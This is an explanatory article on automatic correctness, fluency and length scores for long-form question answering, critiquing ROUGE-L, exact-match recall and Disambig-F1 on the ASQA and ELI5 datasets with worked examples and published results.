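# Correctness, Fluency and Length as Automatic Scores for Long-Form Answers

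## Long-form questions, the ASQA and ELI5 datasets, and the three scores

Question answering is the field of computer science that builds systems to answer questions in ordinary language. For decades, most of these systems gave short answers, such as a name, a date or a phrase. In long-form question answering, a system writes a paragraph or more, either because the question calls for an explanation or because it has several right answers and the reader needs to see how they relate. Chatbots and search engines that write out their results now do this for a very large number of people. Researchers sometimes pay people to read and compare the answers, but this is slow and expensive, so they mostly use scores that a program can compute. Three common scores are correctness, fluency and length. Correctness is meant to measure how much of the expected content an answer contains, fluency is meant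 to measure how well it reads, and length is the number of words.

Short answers are easy to score because two people who know the answer will usually write the same words, so a program can check a system's answer against the accepted one. *ELI5* (Fan, Jernite and colleagues, 2019) reports that the average answer is two words long in TriviaQA, a dataset of trivia questions, and about three words long in SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset.

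Fan and colleagues describe a long answer as "one of several valid ways of addressing the query". One of their questions is how jellyfish function without brains or nervous systems. The human answer, 327 words long, first corrects the question (jellyfish do have a rough nervous system), then discusses their short life span and the water in their bodies. An equally good answer could skip the water and describe the nerve cells. *How Do We Answer Complex Questions* (2022) examined long answers from Reddit, from trained annotators who had searched the web, and from Wikipedia. In all three sources, around half of the sentences did something other than answer the question directly, such as giving an example or side information. About one Reddit answer in ten rejected an assumption in the question, as the jellyfish answer does. Two good answers may therefore agree on the core and share almost nothing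 else, and a program that compares them word for word will count the difference as a fault.

Most automatic scores start by comparing the system's answer with a reference answer, which is a person's answer to the same question, or with facts taken from that reference. The value of the comparison depends on who wrote the reference and under what instructions, and the ASQA and ELI5 datasets differ greatly in this respect.

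### Where the two datasets come from

ASQA (Answer Summaries for Questions which are Ambiguous) is a dataset of factual questions that have more than one right answer. For example, "Who was the ruler of France in 1830?" has two, because France changed rulers that year. An earlier dataset, AmbigQA, had already listed the separate readings of such questions, with a short answer to each. In *ASQA*, Stelmakh, Luan and colleagues (2022) argued that this list may not satisfy the person who asked, because it doesn't explain how the answers are connected. They wanted a paragraph that would name both rulers of 1830 and explain that a revolution replaced one with the other.

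ASQA's questions come from the 7,207 AmbigQA questions that at least one annotator had found ambiguous. Some of these had as many as 46 readings, far too many for one coherent paragraph, so the researchers dropped the 417 questions with more than six. They removed another 474 because their own annotators had doubts about the listed readings. That left 6,316 questions, each with two to six readings and a short answer to each. Two readings can share the same short answer. For example, Rick Kriseman won the race for mayor of St. Petersburg, Florida, in both 2013 and 2017. Of the 6,316 questions, 4,353 are for training, 948 for development and 1,015 for testing. The dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine-learning software library, lists only the training and development questions, which may be why published ASQA scores tend to come from the development questions.

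Twenty-seven native English speakers wrote the paragraphs after training. Each annotator studied the instructions, tried three questions, went over the mistakes in a video session, and then took a five-question exam. The training seems to have helped, since some annotators left out whole readings in the self-study round, but the exam answers were consistently good. During the main task, annotators saw the question, its readings, the short answers and passages from Wikipedia. The paragraph had to contain every short answer, explain why the question is ambiguous, read fluently and be based on Wikipedia. Each development and test question has two paragraphs, written by different annotators. The average length is 64.8 words.

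ELI5 takes its questions and answers from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for explanations simple enough for a small child. Fan and colleagues collected threads up to July 2018. They kept a question if its upvotes exceeded its downvotes by at least two and at least one answer met the same threshold, which left about 272,000 questions. They used the highest-voted answer as the reference. In 63% of the threads, at least one other answer also passed the filter, so the reference is often one of several answers that the dataset's own rule counts as acceptable. The questions average 42 words because people tend to add a paragraph on what exactly puzzles them, and "why" and "how" questions are the most common.

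The Reddit users who wrote ELI5's answers had no training for the task, and Reddit votes reward what readers like, which may not be what is true. Fan and colleagues read a random sample of 500 and judged that 94.5% of the reference answers fully addressed the question. Even so, a question can have other good answers. Stelmakh and colleagues give the example "How can different animals perceive different colors?" One writer might begin with the cells of the eye, another with evolution, and a third with what bees see. ASQA gives a program a fixed list of things to look for, but ELI5 has no such list, and it is hard to see how anyone would write one for a question like this.

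Reported average lengths for ELI5 answers also differ. Fan and colleagues report 130.6 words. *Read before Generate! Faithful Long Form Question Answering with Machine Reading* (2022) gives 130 for a later edition of the dataset, which has 272,634 training questions and only 1,507 for development. Stelmakh and colleagues give 103.0 for the development set. The gap probably comes from which answers each group counted. The table with the lower figure shows twelve answers per question, while the original count pairs each question with a single answer, and the top-voted answer may well be longer than the rest. The difference matters if length is one of the scores, because a system whose answers average 115 words would be above the average by one figure and below it by the other.

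### Correctness, fluency and length

The ASQA question "When did the US break away from England?" has two readings, each with its own accepted short answer. A person may want the date the United States declared independence, July 2, 1776, or the date of the treaty that formally ended the war and confirmed the separation, September 3, 1783. Many people would say July 4, but Bomboy (2024) explains in *When is the real Independence Day* that the Continental Congress officially declared independence on July 2. It adopted the text of the Declaration on July 4. A long answer can include all of this. One of the prompts in *Generate, Discriminate, Evolve* (2025) contains a worked answer that gives July 2, adds that people now commemorate the event on July 4, and then gives the Treaty of Paris and its date. That answer is 66 words long, almost exactly the ASQA average.

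The correctness scores on ASQA and ELI5 mostly measure recall, the share of the expected content that an answer contains, so an answer can score high even if it also contains many false statements. For example, if a question about when the US declared independence has two accepted dates, an answer that gives only July 2, 1776 has a recall of one half. Adding the second date makes recall complete. If the answer then adds the false statement that the break became final only with the Treaty of Ghent in 1814, recall stays the same because both expected dates are still there. Precision, the share of the answer's own statements that are right, falls from two out of two to two out of three.

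On ASQA, a program can measure recall by searching the system's answer for the expected short answers. ELI5 has no short answers, so the expected content has to be whole claims, which a system may express in different words from the reference. Researchers therefore use an entailment model, a trained model that takes two texts and predicts whether the first implies the second. Its predictions can be wrong. For example, "Congress declared independence on July 2, 1776" implies "Congress declared independence in the 1770s", but the second sentence does not imply the first because it doesn't give the exact date. To score an ELI5 answer, the program gives the model the system's answer as the first text and a short claim from the reference as the second, then counts how many claims the model predicts are implied.

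A fluent answer reads smoothly and coherently. People can rate fluency directly, as when Fan and colleagues had crowdworkers grade answers on a five-point scale from "very poorly written" to "easily readable". The usual automatic score, MAUVE, estimates how closely a set of machine answers resembles a set of human ones, on a scale from 0 to 1 that papers often print as 0 to 100. It is not meaningful for a single answer. A fluent sentence can also be false, such as "The United States broke away from England in 1812, after a short and popular war."

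Length is the average number of words per answer, counted by splitting each answer at the spaces. It is the simplest of the three scores but the hardest to interpret as a grade, because no length is right in itself. "The US declared independence on July 2, 1776; Britain recognized it on September 3, 1783" covers both dates in 15 words. The worked answer in the prompt uses 66 words to cover the same dates and explains more. Whether the extra words help depends on the reader, and the only readily available comparison is the length of human answers to the same questions. Researchers report length mainly because it affects the other scores. A longer answer has more chances to mention an expected fact, and length also affects MAUVE.

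### ALCE and the common set of scores

Each dataset originally had its own scores. Fan and colleagues measured word overlap with the top-voted Reddit answer for ELI5, and Stelmakh and colleagues devised new scores based on the short answers for ASQA. Many later papers share a set of scores from ALCE, a benchmark developed at Princeton University. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE to test whether language models can back up what they write. A system receives a question and a collection of passages, 21 million from Wikipedia for ASQA and 899 million from the web for ELI5. It must find relevant passages, write an answer and cite the passages that support each statement. ALCE also includes QAMPARI, a dataset of questions with lists as answers, such as the films in which the actress Gong Li appeared.

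Gao and colleagues state that they randomly selected 1,000 questions from the development set of each dataset, but ASQA's development set has only 948. An ALCE average on ASQA therefore covers at most that many questions, and differences of a point or so between systems deserve some caution at that size.

Gao and colleagues measure fluency with MAUVE on ASQA and ELI5, but not on the dataset with list answers. They treat it mainly as a sanity check, because most language models already write fluently and the score is sensitive to length and style. Correctness on ASQA is measured by exact-match recall, the share of a question's accepted short answers that appear word for word in the long answer. ELI5 uses claim recall, the share of short claims from the reference answer that an entailment model classifies as implied by the system's answer. Gao and colleagues define correctness as being accurate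 and covering all aspects of interest, but these two scores measure only coverage. Average answer length is left out of the main tables and reported in the appendix, alongside a word-overlap score called ROUGE-L. ChatGPT averaged 40 words per ASQA answer when given five retrieved passages, compared with 65 for the human annotators.

ALCE has a fourth score, citation quality, which measures whether the cited passages support the statements that cite them. It was the main reason for building the benchmark, but it measures the link between an answer and its sources rather than the answer's text itself.

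Other groups adopted this set of scores, though seldom all of it. *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports correctness and citation quality in its main table and describes the remaining scores in an appendix. In *FineRef*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained fairly small language models to find and repair their own citation errors and tested them on ALCE's versions of ASQA and ELI5. They report MAUVE, the recall-based correctness scores, a combined citation score and ROUGE-L, with no column for length. Their rows for ChatGPT and GPT-4 show the same fluency and correctness figures that Gao and colleagues published in 2023. A fixed set of scores lets researchers compare a new system with older ones without running the older ones again.

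Peng and colleagues' table labels the correctness columns for both ASQA and ELI5 "EM Rec.", for exact-match recall, but the ELI5 figures for ChatGPT and GPT-4, 12.0 and 14.2, are ALCE's claim recall. Anyone who went by the label would think that a program had searched the ELI5 answers for accepted short answers, which ELI5 does not have.

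## Correctness as word overlap: ROUGE-L

The earliest work on ELI5 borrowed its correctness score from research on automatic summaries. *ROUGE* (Lin, 2004) introduced a software package that compares a machine's summary with human ones. Grading the summaries by hand would have taken more than 3,000 hours for a large contest. ROUGE stands for Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation. Of the package's several scores, the usual one for long answers became ROUGE-L, where the L stands for "longest common subsequence".

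A common subsequence of two texts is a series of words that occurs in both in the same order, though other words may come in between. Lin's example is the sentence "police killed the gunman". "Police kill the gunman" shares three words with it in order: "police", "the" and "gunman". "The gunman kill police" has the same three words, but its longest common subsequence with the original is only "the gunman", because "police" now comes last. This sensitivity to word order can also lower the score of a good match. "The gunman police killed" has all four of the original words, but its longest common subsequence with the original is only two words long.

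### How to compute the score

A program usually drops capitals and punctuation and splits both texts into words. Some versions also reduce words to their stems, so that "declared" matches "declares". The program then finds L, the length of the longest common subsequence, by filling in a grid with a row for each word of the reference and a column for each word of the answer. Where the two words match, the cell takes the value diagonally above it plus one. Otherwise it takes the larger of the values above and to the left. The last cell holds L. If the answer has n words and the reference has m, then:

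- precision = L / n
- recall = L / m
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2L / (n + m)

F1 is 1 if the two texts are identical and 0 if they share no words. Papers often multiply it by 100. Lin's formula also has a weight that sets the balance between precision and recall. For the summary contests, Lin set it so that only recall counted. This probably did little harm, since contest summaries had a target length, such as 100 words. Answers to questions have no target length, and a system could raise its recall by writing more, so researchers normally weight precision and recall equally.

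Suppose the 15-word reference answer to "When did the US break away from England?" is "The US declared independence on July 2, 1776; Britain recognized it on September 3, 1783." One system gives both dates correctly but words the rest differently: "Congress voted to separate on July 2, 1776, and the Treaty of Paris made the break official on September 3, 1783." Another gets both dates wrong: "The US declared independence on July 4, 1778; Britain recognized it on September 5, 1789."

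| Answer | Words (n) | Matched words (L) | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right dates, different wording | 21 | 8 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Wrong dates, same wording | 15 | 11 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The right answer shares only the two dates and the word "on" before each with the reference, while the wrong answer differs from the reference only in the four numbers the person asking wanted to know.

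Having several references helps a little. Lin scores the answer against each reference separately and keeps the highest score, and Stelmakh and colleagues do the same with ASQA's two paragraphs. Suppose a second annotator wrote, "Congress declared independence on July 2, 1776, and the Treaty of Paris ended the war on September 3, 1783." The right answer shares 15 words with this 19-word reference, so its score rises to 0.75. The wrong answer shares only six words with it, so its score stays at 0.73, from the first reference, which is now 0.02 below the right answer's.

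For answers of several sentences, Lin's version of ROUGE-L compares each reference sentence with every sentence of the answer and pools the matched words. For example, if one answer sentence matches the first and second words of a five-word reference sentence, and another matches the first, third and fifth, the pooled match is four words. Stelmakh and colleagues use this version on ASQA. Other researchers treat each text as one long sequence, so two scores labelled "ROUGE-L" may be calculated differently.

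### ROUGE-L on ELI5

Fan and colleagues knew that most ELI5 questions have several good answers, but they still found ROUGE useful for ranking similar models. However, their results showed that ROUGE-L can be higher for a less accurate system. Their best system, which wrote its own sentences, scored 23.1 on ROUGE-L, while a system that copied sentences from web pages scored 17.5. People preferred the first system's answers in only 57% of comparisons. When the researchers checked a sample against the web pages, they judged 40% of the copied answers accurate, but only 19% of the first system's answers fully accurate.

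Fan and colleagues also tested language models, which simply continue a text word by word. One scored 20.5 and another 23.1, both higher than the copying system. Yet when people compared answers, they judged the language model's worse than any other system's at least 91% of the time. Its answer about jellyfish says over and over that a nerve is like a muscle. The researchers concluded that ROUGE can rank models of the same general design but can't compare a system that writes its answers with one that copies them.

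Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021) tested the score directly in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*. Their system, which finds seven Wikipedia passages for each question and then writes an answer, took first place on the public ELI5 leaderboard. The leaderboard is part of KILT, a benchmark of several tasks that need outside knowledge, and it scores each answer by its best match among the human answers to the question.

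They then tested how high a useless answer could score and how low a good one could score. For the useless answers, they repeated the question five times or picked a random answer from the training questions. For the good ones, they took the longest human answer to each question and scored it against the other human answers. The table gives the ROUGE-L scores on the validation questions, which researchers use to check a system during development. RAG and BART + DPR are earlier systems that also retrieve passages before writing an answer.

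| What was scored as the answer | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| RAG | 16.1 |
| Random answer to a training question | 16.2 |
| BART + DPR | 18.5 |
| The question, copied five times | 20.0 |
| Longest human answer | 21.2 |
| Krishna and colleagues' system | 24.4 |

Copying the question scored higher than both earlier systems, and the new system scored higher than the human answers. But on the leaderboard's hidden test questions, the copied question scored 16.9, above RAG at 14.1 and just below BART + DPR at 17.4.

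The human score may be a little low. Reddit users can read the answers already in a thread and may avoid repeating them, which would make the human answers less alike than if people wrote them separately. Each human answer also has one fewer reference to match, because the program can't compare it with itself. Taking the closest pair of human answers for each question raises the score to 26.2, which is still only 6.2 points above the score for copying the question.

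To find out which answers were better, Krishna and colleagues recruited 20 volunteers, mostly graduate students in computer science. The volunteers saw a question with the system's answer and the longest human answer, in random order, and chose the one that answered the question better. They could look things up, and they could call it a tie. Of 203 judgments, 68% favored the human answer, 14% favored the system's, and 18% were ties. On factual correctness, with only 86 judgments, the human answer was preferred by 76% to 2%. A second version of the system, set to vary its wording more, lost to the human answer by 72% to 17%.

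The volunteers spent about two minutes on average on each pair of answers. They were not experts and often didn't know the topics, and the sample is small, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere. Still, the gap is far too wide to fit with the ROUGE-L scores, which put the system three points ahead. In interviews, the volunteers said both answers were often fluent and similar in style, but one eventually wandered off topic.

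### Why bad answers score well

Krishna and colleagues suspect that ROUGE-L fails on ELI5 because the answers are long and many different ones are acceptable. The words that two good answers share may be mostly ones like "the", "of", "to" and "is". ROUGE-L counts matched words even when they aren't next to each other, so it can find these common words in almost any two English paragraphs. A random answer from the same forum also has the forum's style, which adds more matches.

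In one example, a question about protecting electronics from solar flares, a random training answer about "fast lanes" and "slow lanes" scored 19.4 on ROUGE-L. The human answer, which explained how to seal a metal container, scored 18.6.

Copying the question can score well on ROUGE-L because a good answer usually repeats some of the question's words. An answer about jellyfish will mention jellyfish, brains and nerves, so a copy of the question matches these words without answering it. In the example about US independence, the question shares "the US" with the reference and scores 0.17. Repeating the question can add matches if the reference uses the same words again later. Krishna and colleagues chose five copies because longer outputs tend to score higher on ELI5.

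Human answers to the same question are much more alike on ASQA than on ELI5, since the ASQA annotators worked from the same list of short answers. Stelmakh and colleagues found that pairs of human answers had an average ROUGE-L of 49.6 on ASQA but 16.9 on ELI5. On ASQA, repeating the question eight times scored 15.3, while their best ordinary system scored 43.0. ROUGE-L can therefore separate a real attempt from an empty one on ASQA, but it can barely do so on ELI5.

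ROUGE-L is still a poor guide to whether the facts are right. A model that answered ASQA questions from memory, with no passages to read, scored 33.5 even though its answers contained only about a tenth of the expected short answers. It had presumably learned the style of ASQA answers from the training paragraphs.

### The case for keeping it

Stelmakh and colleagues knew about the problems with ROUGE-L on ELI5 but kept it as one half of a combined score for ASQA, because the scores based on short answers are designed to measure only recall and don't directly penalize false or irrelevant text. Padding may still lower one of those scores indirectly, since it relies on a question-answering model that extra text is likely to confuse. ROUGE-L divides by the answer's length, so unmatched words always lower it.

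One system they tested returned a whole Wikipedia passage, 197 words long on average. The passages contained 45.0% of the expected short answers, compared with 41.0% for the best system that wrote its own answers, in about 72 words. On ROUGE-L, the passages scored 30.5 and the written answers 43.0. When the researchers compared answers to 45 questions without knowing which system produced them, they rated the two systems about equally. Using ROUGE-L correctly removed the passages' lead, but it gave the written answers a large lead that the researchers' ratings didn't show.

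The penalty also applies to useful text. Suppose a system gives the exact 15-word reference answer about US independence, then adds the false sentence "The break became final only with the Treaty of Ghent in 1814." Recall stays at 1, but precision falls to 15/27 and F1 drops from 1 to 0.71. F1 would drop by the same amount if the system instead added the true and helpful sentence "Americans celebrate July 4, when Congress adopted the text of the Declaration", because both sentences have 12 words.

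Extra words raise F1 whenever the share of them that match the reference is more than half the current F1, so the penalty for adding words depends on the score so far. On ASQA, an answer that scores 0.43 gains only if more than about one in five of the added words match. On ELI5, where scores are near 0.20, about one in ten is enough, and common words alone may match that often. ROUGE-L therefore penalizes padding much more on ASQA than on ELI5. For ALCE, Gao and colleagues measured correctness on ELI5 with claim recall instead of ROUGE, because ROUGE doesn't reflect correctness well there.

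### Use in 2025 and 2026

ROUGE-L is still common. Xian and Fan (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering*, found that most evaluations of long answers still rely on matching strings or short runs of words. *LLMs to Support a Domain Specific Knowledge Assistant* (2025) uses ROUGE-L for free-text answers, saying that it measures content "regardless of word order", but Lin's gunman sentences show that word order affects the score. *Retrieval as Generation* (2026) averages ROUGE-L with two other ROUGE scores, which count shared single words and shared pairs of adjacent words. It reports the average as "ROUGE", which can't be compared with a ROUGE-L score.

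Peng and colleagues report ROUGE-L on ALCE's questions separately from correctness, in a column headed "Similarity", which is a fair description of what it measures. The systems in their main table score between 34.9 and 41.0 on ASQA and between 16.9 and 22.0 on ELI5. The ELI5 scores are close to those Krishna and colleagues got from random answers and copied questions, but the comparison is rough because the two groups used different sets of questions.

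One task at CLEF 2026, a conference where research groups compete on shared tasks, asked systems to answer 47 questions from scientific papers. The organizers supplied ten documents per question and used ROUGE-L as one of their main scores. Michaels and Johnson (2026, *DS@GT ARC at LongEval*) entered answers from two commercial models. GPT-5.5 scored higher on ROUGE-L than Claude Opus 4.7 (0.188 versus 0.169), but its answers covered 31% of the separate pieces of information the organizers expected, compared with 44% for Claude.

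Yang and Wu (2026), in *Candidate-Constrained Retrieval-Augmented Generation for LongEval-RAG*, submitted nine versions of their system to the same task. These scored between 0.147 and 0.167, well above the 0.082 of the organizers' simple baseline. Two of the nine had effectively the same settings, yet one scored 0.147 and the other 0.155, which Yang and Wu attribute mainly to how the final answers happened to be worded. This difference of 0.008 is 40% of the gap between their best and worst versions.

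## Correctness as matching short answers: exact-match recall and the ASQA scores

ROUGE-L gives the word "on" as much weight as the year 1776. ASQA lists short answers for each question, so a program can look only for those instead. Stelmakh and colleagues built two correctness scores on these lists. The simpler one is exact-match recall (STR-EM), which ALCE also uses.

### How to compute exact-match recall

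The program first normalizes the texts so that trivial differences don't prevent a match. Gao and colleagues use rules similar to those for SQuAD, which lowercase the text, delete punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the", and remove extra spaces. For example, "July 2, 1776" becomes "july 2 1776". For each reading of the question, the program then checks whether the short answer appears as an unbroken string in the long answer. Some short answers have aliases, such as "Kriseman" for "Rick Kriseman", and any alias counts as a match. If a question has n readings and the long answer contains the short answers to h of them, the long answer's score is h / n. The system's score is the average over all questions.

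The program averages within each question first, so every question has the same weight. If a system finds both short answers to one question and one of five to another, its score is (1 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.60, although it found only three of the seven short answers (3/7 = 0.43).

The running example, "When did the US break away from England?", has the short answers "July 2, 1776" and "September 3, 1783". The table shows scores for four invented answers, assuming neither date has an alias. The last column gives ROUGE-L against the earlier 15-word reference answer.

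| Answer | Exact-match recall | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| Good answer: "Congress voted to separate on July 2, 1776, and the Treaty of Paris made the break official on September 3, 1783." | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| Same answer, other date format: "Congress voted to separate on 2 July 1776, and the Treaty of Paris made the break official on 3 September 1783." | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| Denial: "It is a myth that the US declared independence on July 2, 1776, or that Britain recognized it on September 3, 1783." | 1.00 | 0.81 |
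| Bare list: "July 2, 1776; July 4, 1776; September 3, 1783; January 14, 1784." | 1.00 | 0.44 |

The second answer is as good as the first but gets no marks, because "2 july 1776" and "july 2 1776" are different strings. The denial gets full marks even though it tells the reader that both correct dates are wrong. The bare list also gets full marks, although a reader couldn't tell which date belongs to which event. A match doesn't have to end at the end of a word either, so a short answer of "May 1" would match "May 12".

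Real answers have similar problems. Stelmakh and colleagues print a few answers from T5, a Google language model that they trained on ASQA. One question asks when "under God" was added to the Pledge of Allegiance, the American oath of loyalty to the flag. The question has five readings, and the answer to two of them is June 14, 1954. T5 wrote a short history of the pledge that gives this date for the latest change to the wording but never mentions "under God". By the definition above, the answer still scores 2/5, close to the system's average of 41.0%.

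The question about the mayor's race in St. Petersburg has readings for 2017, 2013 and 2009. T5 wrote that Rick Kriseman won in 2016, when there was no election, and that his opponent won in 2017. It didn't mention 2013 or 2009. The name "Kriseman" still matches two of the three readings, 2013 and 2017, so the answer scores 0.67.

ALCE adds a step before scoring that cuts each answer off at a line break, because some of the older models Gao and colleagues tested ran on with irrelevant text. This can lower the score of a good answer. For example, a system that opens with "There are two possible dates:" and then lists them on separate lines would lose both dates.

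The ASQA annotators' own answers score 98.4. Their software warned them if a short answer was missing, but they could override the warning if they had already written an equivalent. For example, if the short answers to two readings were "four seasons" and "4 seasons", they could use either one, but exact matching would find only the one they used.

### Disambig-F1 and the DR score

Stelmakh and colleagues considered their second score, Disambig-F1, the more principled one. It measures whether a reader could use the long answer to answer each reading of the question. The reader is RoBERTa, a language model trained on the second version of SQuAD to pick out the words in a passage that answer a question. The program gives RoBERTa the system's long answer as the passage, along with one specific reading, such as "When did the US declare independence from England?" It then compares the words RoBERTa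 picks with the accepted short answer. With N questions, n(k) readings of question k, and F1(k, i) as the word overlap for reading i of that question:

Disambig-F1 = (1/N) Σₖ (1/n(k)) Σᵢ F1(k, i)

The F1 here balances precision and recall as in ROUGE-L but ignores word order, so if RoBERTa picks "2 July 1776", it gets full credit against "July 2, 1776". Wrong answers can also get partial credit. "July 4, 1776" shares two of its three words with the right date and scores 0.67. "Rick Baker", the losing candidate in St. Petersburg, scores 0.5 against "Rick Kriseman" because the first names match.

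Disambig-F1 should handle the bare list better than exact-match recall does, since nothing in the list connects a date with an event and RoBERTa's choice would be a guess. Stelmakh and colleagues argue more generally that the short answers to the other readings act as distractors, so a system can't easily raise its score by naming all of them without context. The denial is harder to catch because the right date still comes straight after "declared independence on", and RoBERTa may well pick it.

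The researchers combined Disambig-F1 with ROUGE-L in one overall score, called DR for Disambiguation-ROUGE:

DR = √(Disambig-F1 × ROUGE-L)

The ASQA paper leaves exact-match recall out of its overall score because that metric measures the same thing as Disambig-F1. The overall score is the square root of Disambig-F1 times ROUGE-L. The paper's best ordinary system, T5 with five retrieved passages, scored 26.4 on Disambig-F1 and 43.0 on ROUGE-L, which gives √1,135.2 = 33.7. The annotators' answers scored 77.4 and 49.4, which gives √3,823.6 = 61.8. Both results match the published figures.

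DR is the geometric mean of ROUGE-L and Disambig-F1 (the square root of their product), so it stays low if either score is low. The researchers chose it so that a system couldn't do well by raising one score at a large cost to the other. Repeating the question eight times scores 15.3 on ROUGE-L but 0.2 on Disambig-F1. An ordinary average of the two would be about 7.8, while the published DR is 1.5.

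The geometric mean doesn't help if both parts fail in the same way. Suppose RoBERTa picks the right dates from both the good answer and the denial in the table above. Disambig-F1 is then 1 for both, and the DR scores are √0.44 = 0.67 for the good answer and √0.81 = 0.90 for the denial.

### The validation with human judges

To check their scores, Stelmakh and colleagues took 45 random questions from the development set and collected six answers to each. Four came from systems. One system copied the top retrieved passage whole, and the other three were T5 with no passages, one passage and five passages. People wrote the other two answers, which were the original ASQA annotation and an answer by someone who saw only the question and had to find its possible interpretations and the facts alone.

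The researchers judged the answers themselves, without being told where each one came from. For each answer, they checked which readings of the question a person could answer correctly from it. Accuracy is the average share of readings that passed this check. They also split the six answers to each question into three pairs and chose the better answer in each pair on comprehensiveness, fluency and overall impression. A win earned one point and a tie half a point, and they converted the points to a percentage. The table shows their judgments beside the automatic scores.

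| Source of the answers | Exact-match recall | Disambig-F1 | DR | Accuracy (judges) | Overall preference (judges) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, no passages | 10.3 | 7.4 | 15.7 | 8.4 | 21.1 |
| T5, one passage | 33.6 | 21.2 | 29.2 | 25.7 | 41.1 |
| T5, five passages | 41.0 | 26.4 | 33.7 | 28.0 | 36.7 |
| Top passage, copied | 45.0 | 25.8 | 28.1 | 36.1 | 37.8 |
| People given only the question | 51.8 | 39.0 | 42.3 | 52.7 | 74.4 |
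| Original annotators | 98.4 | 77.4 | 61.8 | 94.3 | 88.9 |

The researchers report correlations on a scale where 100 is perfect. Disambig-F1 correlates at 99.4 with accuracy as assessed by the judges, compared with 72.4 for ROUGE-L. DR has the highest correlation with overall preference, at 95.2, but Disambig-F1 alone reaches 92.9, and the researchers note that this difference is not statistically significant.

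These correlations look stronger than they are, because each is computed from only six points, two of which are for human answers. The original annotators' answers are far above everything else on every measure, and T5 without passages is far below, so any score that gets these extremes right will have a high correlation. For example, the paper gives no correlation between exact-match recall and accuracy, but the averages in the table yield about 99, even though the bare list and the denial show how easily exact-match recall goes wrong.

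The three systems in the middle are a harder test because they are similar in quality, like the systems researchers normally compare with such scores. T5 with five passages has the highest DR of the three, 4.5 points above T5 with one, but the judges ranked it last on overall preference. Its Disambig-F1 is also just above that of the copied passage, though the judges found the passage clearly more accurate, at 36.1 to 28.0. Stelmakh and colleagues write that the shortfall in Disambig-F1 doesn't affect the order of the answers, but in the table it does for this pair.

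Both sides of that comparison are imprecise. Each source was in 45 pairwise comparisons, so one win adds 2.2 points, and the gap between T5 with one passage and T5 with five is two wins. The automatic scores for the systems cover all 948 development questions, which may also explain part of the difference. The study is too small to show whether DR can separate two systems a few points apart.

The judges had also designed the scores, and they measured accuracy with the same list of readings that Disambig-F1 uses. A high correlation between their accuracy ratings and Disambig-F1 therefore shows that RoBERTa is a fair substitute for a person checking the list, but not that the list covers what someone asking the question would want to know. The judges didn't know which source an answer came from, but they may sometimes have guessed, since a copied passage averages 197 words and the T5 answers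 printed in the paper are all in lower case.

### Extra text, missed paraphrases and a realistic ceiling

Because both scores measure only recall, extra text lowers them little or not at all. Extra text may cause RoBERTa to make mistakes when computing Disambig-F1, but the loss can be small next to the gain from including more facts. When Stelmakh and colleagues scored five retrieved passages pasted together, Disambig-F1 was about 44.8, higher than the 39.0 for people who searched for the answer themselves and wrote about 74 words.

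Gao and colleagues tried a similar shortcut on ALCE, using the top retrieved passage, about 100 words long, as the answer. It scored 35.1 on exact-match recall, below ChatGPT (40.4), above Vicuna-13B (31.9) and LLaMA-13B (26.9), and level with another model they tested. ALCE's fluency score is meant to penalize this shortcut. Cutting the passage to its first two sentences restores the fluency score but lowers recall to 18.9.

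The program can also make the opposite error and miss a correct answer that is worded differently, but this seems to matter less on ASQA than one might expect. Most of its short answers are names, dates and numbers, which people tend to write in a few standard ways. If the program often missed paraphrases, exact-match recall would be well below the judges' accuracy, but for the people who saw only the question, the two are almost equal, at 51.8 and 52.7.

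Exact-match recall is higher than the judges' accuracy for every system, by 13 points for T5 with five passages. This is probably because the systems often put the right name or date in the wrong context, as T5 did with the pledge. Exact-match recall therefore likely made the weak systems of 2022 look closer to human performance than they were.

The 51.8 also gives a sense of what a good score is. The people who scored it wrote answers that the judges preferred in about three-quarters of comparisons, yet those answers included only about half of the expected short answers. The writers had no special training for this version of the task, but it is also hard to guess which readings of a question the AmbigQA annotators had in mind. For example, someone who asks when the US broke away from England might be satisfied with 1776 alone. The original annotators' 98.4 is not a fair target for a system,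 because they had the list. In ALCE's main comparison on ASQA, GPT-4 with 20 passages had the best score, 44.4, only about seven points below the people who worked without the list.

A system can also produce many of the short answers from memory. ChatGPT scored 38.3 on ALCE's ASQA questions without passages, only two points less than with five. T5, a much smaller model, had scored 10.3 from memory. A high exact-match recall is therefore weak evidence that a system is good at finding and reading sources.

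ALCE uses exact-match recall instead of Disambig-F1, which Gao and colleagues report was "not as stable", though they give no figures. Some instability is plausible, since Disambig-F1 depends on which words RoBERTa picks from a text unlike its training passages, while a string search gives the same result every time. Exact-match recall is also easier to run and reproduce. But the published validation covers Disambig-F1 and DR, so it doesn't directly support exact-match recall, the score that ALCE made standard.

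### Recall as a training reward

Stelmakh and colleagues suggested using DR to train systems as well as to test them. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a program or a person gives each one a reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. An earlier project had used a reward model based on human comparisons, and an automatic score would be much cheaper.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, used exact-match recall as a training reward. They started with LLaMA-2-7B, a fairly small open model, and trained it to imitate ChatGPT's answers. The model then wrote several versions of each new answer, sentence by sentence, and the program kept the versions with the highest reward for further training. On ASQA, an answer gained 0.2 for each accepted short answer it contained and lost 0.2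 for each one it lacked. Other rewards covered the citations. The researchers also trained versions of the model without some of the rewards to see what each one did. Citation recall in the table is the share of sentences that their cited passages support, and a token is a word or part of a word.

| Rewards used in training | Exact-match recall | Citation recall | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
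| Correctness and citations | 40.2 | 77.7 | 51 |
| Correctness only | 41.3 | 49.5 | 56 |
| Citations only | 39.8 | 79.4 | 56 |

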